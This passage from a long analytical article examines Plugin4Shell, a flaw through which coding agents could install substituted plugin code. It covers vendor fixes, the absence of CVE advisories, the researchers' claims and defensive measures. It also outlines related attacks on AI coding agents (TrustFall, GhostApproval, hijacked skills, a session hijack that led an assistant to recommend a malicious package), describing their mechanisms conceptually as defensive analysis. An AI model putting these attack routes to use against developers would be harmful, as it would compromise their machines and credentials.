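| Codex | 0.146.0 | Available by 12 August, when AIR verified the fix | One changelog item, with no mention of a vulnerability | Fixed |
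| GitHub Copilot | None known | No date | GitHub's statement that its platform blocks names imitating hashes | Unpatched on 17 September; no changelog entry for a fix on 27 September |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google declined on 4 August | Advice to move to Antigravity | Unpatched; consumer users moved to Antigravity in June |

### No CVE number and no advisory

None of the notices in the table is a security advisory, in which a vendor describes a vulnerability and lists the affected and fixed versions. An advisory usually comes with a CVE number, a public identifier for the vulnerability. The Hacker News reported on 18 September that Plugin4Shell had no CVE number and that none of the four vendors had published an advisory. Digital Matters found neither a CVE number nor an advisory in the pages it checked for its 6 October article.

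Plugin4Shell may have had no widely known CVE number by late October. *2 Shell 2 Furious*, a tongue-in-cheek timeline of vulnerabilities with "Shell" in their names, has 13 entries from Shellshock in 2014 to PHP2Shell on 21 October 2026, and 11 of them have at least one CVE number. The exceptions are Plugin4Shell and Click2Shell, which came out a day after Plugin4Shell. Comment2Shell, from 22 September, does have a number. This is weak evidence, because the list is informal and its maker could have overlooked a number or never gone back to add one.

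The vendors did not need to wait for one another to get CVE numbers. These numbers normally go to flaws in particular products, so the same mistake in four separately written agents would probably get four numbers. Anthropic or OpenAI could therefore have obtained one as soon as it released its own fix. Researchers can also request CVE numbers, so AIR could have asked for one.

Anthropic had published advisories before. The one in GitLab's database, CVE-2025-59828, concerns Claude Code itself. On computers with Yarn, a JavaScript package manager, Claude Code ran a command to check Yarn's version. That command could execute code from a project's configuration files before the user had agreed to trust the project. The advisory credits the people who reported the flaw and tells users who update manually to upgrade.

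Another example is OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026), a public vulnerability database entry for a flaw in claude-code-action, which runs Claude Code inside GitHub's automation service. GitHub reviewed the advisory on 10 June, six days before Anthropic fixed Plugin4Shell in version 2.1.179. The advisory rates the flaw as moderate. Plugin4Shell, which AIR describes as high-severity, got no advisory.

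The OSV entry identifies the package, marks all versions before 1.0.74 as affected and lists 1.0.74 as the fixed version, in a format that vulnerability scanners can read. A scanner lists the programs on a company's machines, compares their versions with entries like this one and raises an alert when it finds a match.

Suppose 30 of a company's 400 developers use a version of Claude Code older than 2.1.179. If Plugin4Shell has no CVE entry, the company's scanner has nothing to compare those versions with, and its report will not mention the flaw. An administrator who relies on the report will reasonably conclude that the 30 machines are fine. Many companies also set update deadlines by the severity score in a CVE entry, so even an administrator who has read about Plugin4Shell in the news may have no deadline for fixing it.

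The company could write its own rule for Claude Code and Codex because both have a patched version to test against. For Copilot and Gemini CLI, it could only flag that the program is present.

Organisations that keep software at a fixed version depend on advisories more than those that update automatically. According to the OSV entry, people who followed a movable name for claude-code-action, such as "main", had already received the fix. People who had pinned the tool to a commit had to learn of the flaw and move the pin themselves, because a pin blocks fixes as well as malicious changes. A company that keeps Claude Code or Codex at one tested version must also find out about flaws and update the tool itself, but it had no advisory for Plugin4Shell.

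Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026) describes a similar unannounced fix in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent made by Anomaly. The security company Pillar Security found that a malicious MCP server could run code on a developer's Windows machine while the developer was connecting to it, and reported the flaw at the end of August. About a month later, Anomaly replied that malicious MCP servers were "outside their threat model", meaning that it did not consider itself responsible for defending against them. Anomaly nevertheless patched the flaw on 28 September in version 1.18.33, with no CVE number and no advisory.

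Pillar published its findings on 19 October and warned that scanners would not identify the affected installations. By then, fixes had been available for three weeks in OpenCode and three months in Claude Code, with no public explanation of why users needed them.

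## Publication in September 2026 and the researchers' claims

Researchers Or Nevo, Dor Granat and Niv Hoffman published their findings on Plugin4Shell on AIR's company blog on Thursday, 17 September. In the headline, they described a zero-click vulnerability in the four most popular coding agents, with "millions of agents affected". They gave four reasons for calling the flaw unique: it needed no action by the user, it was the first supply chain vulnerability among AI agents, every major lab had made the same mistake, and no marketplace could fully close the gap. No vendor had issued an advisory, so most users could learn of the flaw only from AIR or from journalists who relied on AIR's account.

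The press largely kept this framing. The Next Web, which credits The Register with the first news report, ran a story four days after the disclosure under a headline about a "single git trick" that beat the agents' safety lock. Help Net Security put "zero-click" in its headline and quoted without comment the claim that this was a first. IlSoftware.it, however, noted in its headline that Codex and Claude Code already had fixes. Digital Matters compared AIR's account with the vendors' public pages and warned that it could not confirm everything, because two of the four vendors had said little in public.

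There is good evidence for the flaw itself beyond AIR's account. Anthropic and OpenAI changed their agents after hearing from AIR, and GitHub and Google did not deny in their reported answers that their agents lacked the check. The claims about how many people the flaw could reach and how new it was need more testing.

### AIR's commercial interest

On 1 September, AIR (2026) began operating publicly and announced that it had raised $50 million in a round led by Sequoia Capital and Greenoaks. Hoffman, who wrote the disclosure with two others, founded the company with Yair Saban, its chief executive. AIR sells what it calls an inline firewall for AI agents, which evaluates skills, plugins and MCP servers before and after a company deploys them. It also runs a marketplace of add-ons it has vetted. In the announcement, AIR used its earlier research to argue that companies need such products.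 The Plugin4Shell disclosure followed 16 days later.

The timing was ordinary, since AIR had told the vendors in June and researchers commonly wait about 90 days before publishing. AIR's commercial interest is easier to see in the text. AIR begins by saying that companies mostly install add-ons from open community marketplaces "rather than a vetted, enterprise-grade one", which is the kind it sells. It also states that companies using its products, Air Marketplace and Air Filter, were not affected. Help Net Security ended its report with that sentence.

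This statement seems to conflict with AIR's argument that a marketplace cannot fully close the gap. Both could be true if Air Marketplace distributes its own copies of plugins, because installation would then not involve the original author's repository. Air Filter might also inspect the files after they arrive. Help Net Security describes neither the method nor any outside test of it, so the statement is best treated as a company's assurance about its own products.

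### "Zero-click"

AIR writes that "no user interaction of any kind is required". This is true only after someone has installed a plugin and, as IlSoftware.it explains, only if the agent updates plugins automatically.

Those updates normally happen after a marketplace approves a new version. A click may well be needed, but it would come from a marketplace reviewer who believes they are releasing the code they have just checked.

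The term "zero-click" is best known from phone spyware, where an attacker chooses a target and sends a message that takes over the phone before the owner opens the message. An attacker using Plugin4Shell has less choice of target, because the attack reaches only people who have a particular plugin. To attack a particular company, someone would have to find out which plugins its developers use and gain control of the repository for one of them. But a single takeover could affect every vulnerable user of a popular plugin.

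Anthropic and GitHub document automatic updates by default for only some marketplaces. There is less evidence that Codex updates plugins automatically by default, and no published evidence that Gemini CLI does. AIR's headline nevertheless applies "zero-click" to all four agents.

TrustFall, an attack that the security company Adversa AI described in May 2026, is a useful comparison because it usually takes one keypress. A software project can include settings files that tell a coding agent to start MCP servers. According to Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*, the agent first asks whether the developer trusts the project, with "yes" already selected. If the developer presses Enter, the servers start with the developer's rights, before the model has done any work. Adversa tested Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI.

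On a server that builds and tests software, TrustFall does not even need the keypress, because Claude Code runs there without anyone to answer questions and so never asks about trust. If a project runs Claude Code on outsiders' proposals, an outsider could propose a change and have a malicious program start as soon as the server processed it, with access to the server's credentials. In that setting TrustFall is a zero-click attack like Plugin4Shell, and arguably an easier one, since the attacker does not have to take over a trusted repository.

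AIR also says that Plugin4Shell leads to "full compromise of the agent and the host it runs on". A malicious plugin has the developer's rights, which are usually enough to read source code and steal credentials. The attacker gains full control of the computer only if the developer is an administrator or the attacker also exploits another flaw. If the agent runs in a container that holds few files and no credentials, the attacker gets less.

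### "Millions of agents"

The four products almost certainly have millions of users between them, so AIR's headline is plausible as a count of installations that contained the flaw, but it is a poor guide to how many people an attacker could have reached. AIR repeats the phrase in its list of what makes the flaw unique, without explaining there how it arrived at the number. That list, Help Net Security and IlSoftware.it give no figure for how many people had a pinned plugin on a code host that permits the attack.

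The number of people exposed could be much smaller than the number of users. In a hypothetical case where the agents have 10 million users and one in five has installed a plugin from someone other than the vendor, 2 million people have such a plugin. If half of them have a pinned plugin, 1 million remain, and if 5% of those plugins are on hosts that allow hash-like branch names, about 50,000 people are exposed. Nobody has published the real proportions, so the actual number could be far higher or lower. The hosting condition does not apply to Gemini CLI, because GitHub's ban on such branch names does not stop the variant that affects it.

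An attacker could reach even the 50,000 only by controlling the right repositories. Many of the people excluded from the calculation are also at risk from a hijacked plugin, because they have no pin for an attacker to bypass.

AIR's funding announcement also says that the company found more than 17,800 public add-ons, with 6.7 million installations, that relied on outside sources of instructions it considered untrusted. These figures are separate from the one above because they cover the weakness that AIR exploited in its first study, not a failure of pinning. The number of users may be below 6.7 million, since one person can install several add-ons.

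AIR could probably make a better estimate for public marketplaces by counting their pinned plugins and checking where the code is kept. Private marketplaces are harder to assess because a company's own catalogue and Git server are usually not visible from outside, though such companies may be among the most exposed. A complete figure would require data from the vendors or the companies themselves.

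### "The first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem"

Taken broadly, this claim is wrong. Attackers were distributing malicious add-ons for AI agents months before AIR found Plugin4Shell. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes the ClawHavoc campaign, apparently the one Koi Security found on ClawHub in February. It also cites ToxicSkills, a study in which the security company Snyk found at least one critical security issue in about 13.4% of the skills it examined. AIR's work on hijacked skills also concerned the supply chain.

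AIR's wording can be read more narrowly, because it refers to a vulnerability and not an attack. When an agent installs a malicious skill listed on a marketplace, the marketplace may be careless, but the agent is working as designed. With Plugin4Shell, the agent's installer failed to deliver what the marketplace had specified. AIR makes a similar distinction, saying that earlier research targeted the model or the agent, while Plugin4Shell attacks the distribution layer beneath them.

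TrustFall complicates the broader claim even on this reading. It spreads through repositories that developers download and open, a kind of software supply, and it affects how several agents load code. However, Anthropic rejected Adversa's report, arguing that a user who trusts a folder consents to everything in it. According to Help Net Security, Adversa accepts that boundary but disputes whether the trust prompt gives developers enough information. An earlier version of Claude Code's prompt included a warning that the project could run code through MCP. It also let developers trust the folder with MCP switched off, an option Anthropic later removed.

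In Plugin4Shell, users agreed to install one version of a plugin but received another, so even a broad reading of their consent would not cover the code that ran. That may help explain why Anthropic fixed Plugin4Shell within about two weeks but declined to treat TrustFall as a flaw.

The claim to be first is more plausible if it covers only flaws in the mechanism that delivers add-ons. Even then, Orca Security had already exploited a marketplace's handling of updates, which is also part of distribution. AIR's strongest claim to novelty is therefore that it showed several agents could install the wrong commit even when the marketplace had recorded the right one. Third-party summaries of the research by Orca, Adversa and Snyk mention no earlier example of this.

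Trent calls Plugin4Shell "a classic supply-chain failure in a new wrapper". That seems fair, since distributors of ordinary software have long known that a program should verify what it downloads. The new part is that the makers of coding agents added a plugin system with access to everything a developer can reach before they applied this lesson to it.

### "One flaw, and every major lab made it"

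All four agents lacked the same final check, so AIR can reasonably speak of one design error, and installer developers had one mistake to correct. But Gemini CLI failed at a different step from the other three, so a code host trying to block the attack faced two problems.

"Every major lab" means the makers of the four agents that AIR names. Other companies also make coding agents, including Amazon and Cursor's developer, Anysphere. It is unclear from the published accounts whether their products had the flaw.

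It is also unclear why four companies made the same mistake. AIR describes an error repeated across the industry but does not accuse anyone of copying code, and neither Help Net Security nor IlSoftware.it reports any shared code. The joint plugin standard cannot be the cause, because it came out in August, after AIR had found the flaw in May. Most likely, programmers at each company used Git in the usual way and trusted the result. Gemini CLI failed differently, which suggests that at least its installer was written separately, though the other three could still have been modeled on a common source.

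Similar mistakes have appeared elsewhere with no sign of shared code. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* describes GhostApproval, which the security company Wiz found in six coding assistants, including Claude Code, Cursor, Amazon Q Developer and Google's Antigravity. It involved symbolic links, a decades-old kind of file that redirects a program to another file. An assistant could ask permission to edit what looked like a harmless file in the project but then change a sensitive file elsewhere. As with Plugin4Shell, several companies built new products on an old feature and overlooked the same risk.

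### Evidence of real attacks

Help Net Security and IlSoftware.it report no attack that used Plugin4Shell. On 26 October, Trent wrote about several real intrusions involving coding agents but described Plugin4Shell only as a finding by researchers. The only working attacks in these accounts are the ones AIR built for its tests.

AIR nevertheless writes, in a passage quoted by Help Net Security, that "the chain is proven end to end". It argues that hijacked skills show takeovers happen at scale, and that Plugin4Shell defeats the defence against them. But AIR demonstrated these two things separately. The 925 skills in its earlier study were not necessarily pinned plugins or victims of real takeovers, and if their code was on GitHub, an attacker could not have used the branch-name variant on them. A fuller demonstration would follow one hijacked plugin from a pinned marketplace entry to a machine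 that updated it. AIR's tests make it likely that such an attack would have worked under the right conditions.

The absence of reported attacks is only moderately reassuring, because an attack would have left a log entry showing a normal installation, and the attacker might have removed the malicious code afterwards. Code hosts that allow hash-like names could search their repositories for such names, but the search would not detect attacks on Gemini CLI or deleted names.

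Criminals also had other ways to get what Plugin4Shell offers. Trent describes an intrusion that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, reported in September, in which an attacker hijacked a developer's active session with a coding assistant. The assistant recommended a malicious package from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Once installed, the package stole source code and access tokens for GitHub. The attacker then released a worm that spread through roughly 100 of the company's internal repositories. This attack didn't require a pin to fail, but the stolen tokens show how an attacker could gain control of repositories, which is the hardest condition for a Plugin4Shell attack to meet.

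### Severity and outside assessments

AIR assigned the "high-severity" label. When Digital Matters checked, there was no CVE entry or vendor advisory, and so no official score to compare it with. By contrast, Amazon, Cursor and Google each rated the GhostApproval flaw critical or high-severity, according to ITPro. Anthropic rejected GhostApproval, as it had rejected TrustFall, but later versions of Claude Code handle symbolic links differently.

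AIR's label is reasonable under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, a flaw scores 8.1 if an attacker can exploit it over a network and do severe damage without an account on the victim's machine or any action by the victim, but only under conditions that are difficult to meet. If the victim has to act, for example by installing a plugin, the score falls to 7.5. Both scores are "high" (7.0 to 8.9). Ignoring the difficult conditions would raise the first score to 9.8, or "critical". These calculations are illustrative, and a vendor might judge the conditions differently. CVSS measures a flaw's severity where it can be exploited, not how many people are exposed, so a high score would not support the claim about millions of agents.

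Outside criticism has been mild. Trent treats the flaw as one sign of a wider problem, that coding agents take in untrusted material while holding a developer's access, and recommends treating the agents themselves as untrusted. *2 Shell 2 Furious* mocks the name, which follows a fashion that began with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability disclosed in 2021 in the Java logging software Log4j. It criticizes announcements of remote code execution for having "a trope problem" but adds that mocking the names doesn't mean the bugs aren't real.

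## What users and organisations can do

Updating the agent is the only complete fix for Plugin4Shell, according to AIR's researchers in Help Net Security's report. Claude Code has the fix from version 2.1.179 and Codex from 0.146.0, which adds the final comparison that was missing. Most people only need to restart the agent. The German technology blog Sakis.Tech (2026) notes that both programs normally update themselves, so action is mainly needed from people who turned off updates or stayed on an old version because it worked.

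Companies that don't want every release on the day it appears can use Anthropic's "stable" channel. According to Anthropic's *Settings reference*, this channel runs about a week behind the newest version and skips releases with major regressions.

Updating does nothing about a plugin that was malicious when reviewers approved it, or one that has no pin.

### Plugins installed before the update

An updated agent probably does not recheck the plugins it already has. OpenAI's changelog item is about verifying checkouts, the step in which Git writes a commit's files to disk. Neither Help Net Security nor Digital Matters mentions a recheck of older installations in either agent. Claude Code normally loads a plugin from its cached copy, so a malicious copy that arrived in May could have remained after the June update and kept running until the agent next downloaded that plugin.

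People who had a pinned plugin from Bitbucket or a self-hosted Git server before they updated can remove the plugin, check that the old cached folder is gone, and reinstall the plugin with the updated agent. If the folder is still there, the agent might reuse it. A security team may prefer to download the approved commit separately, confirm its hash and compare its files with the cached ones. This takes longer but shows whether a substitution happened, which a reinstall would hide.

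If the files differ, the malicious code may already have run. Replacing the plugin won't recover stolen credentials, so the team would also have to revoke and reissue any that the developer's account could access.

### Enforcing a minimum version

An organisation can prevent Claude Code from starting if it is older than a chosen version. The setting, requiredMinimumVersion, works only in managed settings, which an administrator deploys and developers cannot override. An older copy exits when opened and displays a message to update. A similarly named setting, minimumVersion, only stops updates from installing anything older than the stated version, so it would leave a vulnerable copy running.

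The minimum-version setting doesn't block the oldest versions of Claude Code. *Claude Code 2.1.163*, claudekit's summary of that release, lists the setting among its new features, and Anthropic confirms that it needs 2.1.163 or later. A minimum of 2.1.179 therefore stops versions 2.1.163 to 2.1.178, but older versions start as usual because they don't recognise the setting. To find those older copies, administrators need the software inventory in their device-management system and a version rule of their own.

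Administrators should also check for an outdated maximum version setting. The same release introduced this setting, and automatic updates skip any version above the maximum. If a company set it below 2.1.179 while testing and never raised it, the setting is keeping its developers on a vulnerable version.

Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* describes two other ways a floor can fail to take effect:

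- Claude Code checks the minimum only at startup, so a session that someone has left open for weeks carries on with the old version.
- By default, Claude Code takes most managed settings from the highest-ranked source that supplies any and ignores the others without a warning. A floor in a file on each machine may do nothing if the company already sends some other setting from Anthropic's admin console.

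Claude Code's status screen names the source in use, and Anthropic advises checking it on one machine before deploying the file to the rest.

PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml* pairs Claude Code's managed settings with a Codex file called requirements.toml. A company should confirm that the Codex file can set a minimum version before relying on it for that. Either way, device-management software can check the installed version.

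An agent's settings can't control a different agent. eesel AI's *Claude Code admin controls* notes that managed settings can't stop someone with enough control of a machine from running a modified or different program. A developer blocked by Claude Code could open an old copy of Gemini CLI instead.

### Where no fix exists

Copilot users can keep using plugins, but they need to remove any pinned plugins hosted outside GitHub or move them to GitHub, which bans branch names that look like hashes. Keeping Copilot up to date is also worthwhile, because GitHub could add the missing check without announcing it, as Anthropic did.

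Gemini CLI users have fewer options, since the ban doesn't stop their variant and Google won't fix it. They can remove every plugin that comes from a repository they don't control, or replace the program. Sakis.Tech recommends replacing it, arguing that an agent with a known flaw and access to the command line doesn't belong on a machine that holds SSH keys and cloud tokens. That seems right for a work computer. Switching takes time, because users have to learn another tool and rebuild their set-up, and those who move to Antigravity also lose pins.

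### How much a marketplace can do

AIR argues that a marketplace cannot fully protect users from the vulnerability. It considers a partial defence, accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub, but this excludes other supported hosts and leaves Gemini CLI users exposed.

A marketplace can also distribute its own copies of the code it has reviewed. Anthropic's guide to building marketplaces includes a sample catalogue with one plugin in a separate GitHub repository and another in a folder next to the catalogue. When a user installs the plugin in the folder, Claude Code copies it from the marketplace's repository rather than the original author's. An attacker who takes over the author's repository therefore can't change what users install until the marketplace copies a new version.

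AIR's argument therefore applies to marketplaces that point to other people's repositories, but not to those that hold the code themselves. An attacker could still take over the marketplace, but holding the code adds little to that risk, because anyone able to edit a catalogue could already replace the pins in it.

Some marketplaces work this way. The one that accepted AIR's brand-landingpage skill kept the file in its own repository, but this did not remove the risk, because its reviewers had accepted a skill that sent agents to a page AIR could rewrite.

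The marketplace's staff have to copy every approved update, check that each plugin's licence allows redistribution, and accept that an author's security fix won't reach users until the staff copy it. Once Claude Code has installed a plugin, the plugin can't use files outside its own folder, so some plugins need changes first.

### Approved marketplaces and code hosts

Claude Code's strictKnownMarketplaces setting lets an organisation list the marketplaces its staff may use. Claude Code checks the list when someone adds a marketplace and whenever it installs or updates a plugin, so an unlisted marketplace added before the policy existed can't supply new plugins or updates. In June, GitHub (2026) introduced a setting with the same name in public preview for Copilot's command-line version and the VS Code editor. It applies to people whose licences come from a Copilot Business or Enterprise account.

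Such a list keeps out catalogues that nobody has vetted, including the kind PromptArmor used in its demonstration. The drawback is a queue of requests from developers who want something that isn't on it. In Claude Code, administrators should also block the startup options that load a plugin directly, because developers can otherwise use them to get around the list for a single session. Blocking these options requires version 2.1.193 or later.

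Claude Code can also restrict marketplaces by host, for example to those on a company's own GitLab server. This does not defend against Plugin4Shell, because the rule checks the marketplace's address, not the plugin's. An approved marketplace on GitHub can still list a plugin hosted on Bitbucket. An administrator can block that plugin by name, which prevents anyone from installing it and hides it from the marketplace.

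A company that runs its own Git server can block the shared variant by adding a server rule that rejects branch names that look like hashes, as GitHub does. This takes an administrator little time and protects every agent except Gemini CLI.

### Turning off automatic updates

Turning off automatic plugin updates stops a vulnerable agent from fetching new code in the background. However, manual updates are still open to attack, according to Sakis.Tech.

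Switching updates off delays security fixes. If a plugin's author repairs a serious flaw on 2 March and a company reviews updates on the last day of each month, its developers run the flawed version for four more weeks. During that time, attackers can read the fix and work out what it repaired. Plugin4Shell no longer justifies that delay for people with an updated Claude Code or Codex, although a company may still want to review changes before installing them. For Copilot users with pinned plugins on another host, switching updates off makes sense as a stopgap until someone moves or removes those plugins.

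It is important to switch off plugin updates without also stopping the agent's own updates. *Discover and Install Plugins*, a copy of Claude Code's plugin guide on another site, describes a switch for each marketplace that stops only plugin updates, and a general switch that stops both kinds. A further option turns plugin updates back on while the agent's updates stay off. On versions older than 2.1.179, this is the worst combination, because the agent keeps fetching plugins but never receives the fix.

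mpt.solutions' *Your Claude Plugin Marketplace Needs More Than a Git Repo* suggests a compromise in which a company runs two marketplaces with different pins. Volunteers get new versions early from one, and everyone else stays on the other. This gives the company time to notice a broken or openly malicious release. It is weak protection for an unpatched agent, because an attacker could leave the volunteers alone and substitute the code only when the wider group updates.

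### Knowing which plugins are installed

Most of these measures require a company to know where its plugins come from. For all four agents, Digital Matters advises controlling who can add plugin sources and knowing which repositories the pins point to. Since version 2.1.163, Claude Code has been able to list installed plugins, with filters for those switched on or off. Someone still has to open each plugin's marketplace entry, note the repository's address and host, and check whether the entry has a pin.

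An inventory of plugins can quickly narrow down where a team may be exposed. For example, a team that finds all its Copilot plugins are hosted on GitHub is not exposed to this flaw through Copilot and can work on something else. However, an inventory doesn't prevent attacks by itself, and it goes out of date whenever a marketplace changes an address.

### Limiting what a plugin can reach

The damage a malicious plugin can do depends on what the developer's account can access. Anthropic's sample managed settings block Claude Code from reading a project's secrets folder and the file where developers often keep passwords. Such rules restrict how the model uses its tools, but they would probably not stop a plugin's own script, which, as Red Hat notes, runs without the model.

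Anthropic's lock on hooks is also weaker than it sounds. It blocks hooks from users and projects but still allows those from most plugins. A different setting allows only hooks in managed settings, which is closer to what a worried administrator would want, but it also disables plugins that depend on their hooks.

Limits outside the agent are more dependable. A company can run the agent in a container that holds only the current project, give developers cloud credentials that expire within hours, and restrict which addresses their machines can contact. eesel AI recommends enforcing policy through device management, narrow cloud permissions and network rules. These limits also help against malicious skills, bad packages and attacks nobody has thought of yet. They are the most burdensome measures here, because developers lose some convenience every day and someone has to maintain the containers.

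### One company, two agents

A hypothetical company has 120 developers. 80 use a current version of Claude Code, and 40 use Copilot through a business account. Both groups install plugins from the company's marketplace on GitHub, which lists 15 plugins, all pinned. Eleven of the plugins are on GitHub, and four are on the company's own Git server, which allows branch names that look like hashes.

| Measure | 80 developers on Claude Code | 40 developers on Copilot |
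|---|---|---|
| Update the agent | Done; set a minimum version and search for copies older than 2.1.163 | Keep up to date, but expect no known fix |
| The 11 plugins on GitHub | No action | No action |
| The 4 plugins on the company's server | Check copies installed before the update | Check existing copies, then move the plugins to GitHub or remove them |
| Automatic plugin updates | Company's choice | Off until the 4 plugins have moved |
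| Approved-marketplace list | Useful against other attacks | Useful against other attacks |

The security team can move the four plugins to GitHub by copying their repositories and changing the addresses in the catalogue. A faithful copy of a Git repository keeps the same hashes, so the pins and earlier reviews can stay as they are. If the company's rules forbid keeping that code on GitHub, it can make its own server reject names that look like hashes. This would stop an intruder with one developer's stolen password from using the trick, but an intruder who controlled the server could remove the rule.

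Six of the 40 Copilot users also have Claude Code. They need the measures in both columns, because updating one agent does not change how the other installs the same plugin.
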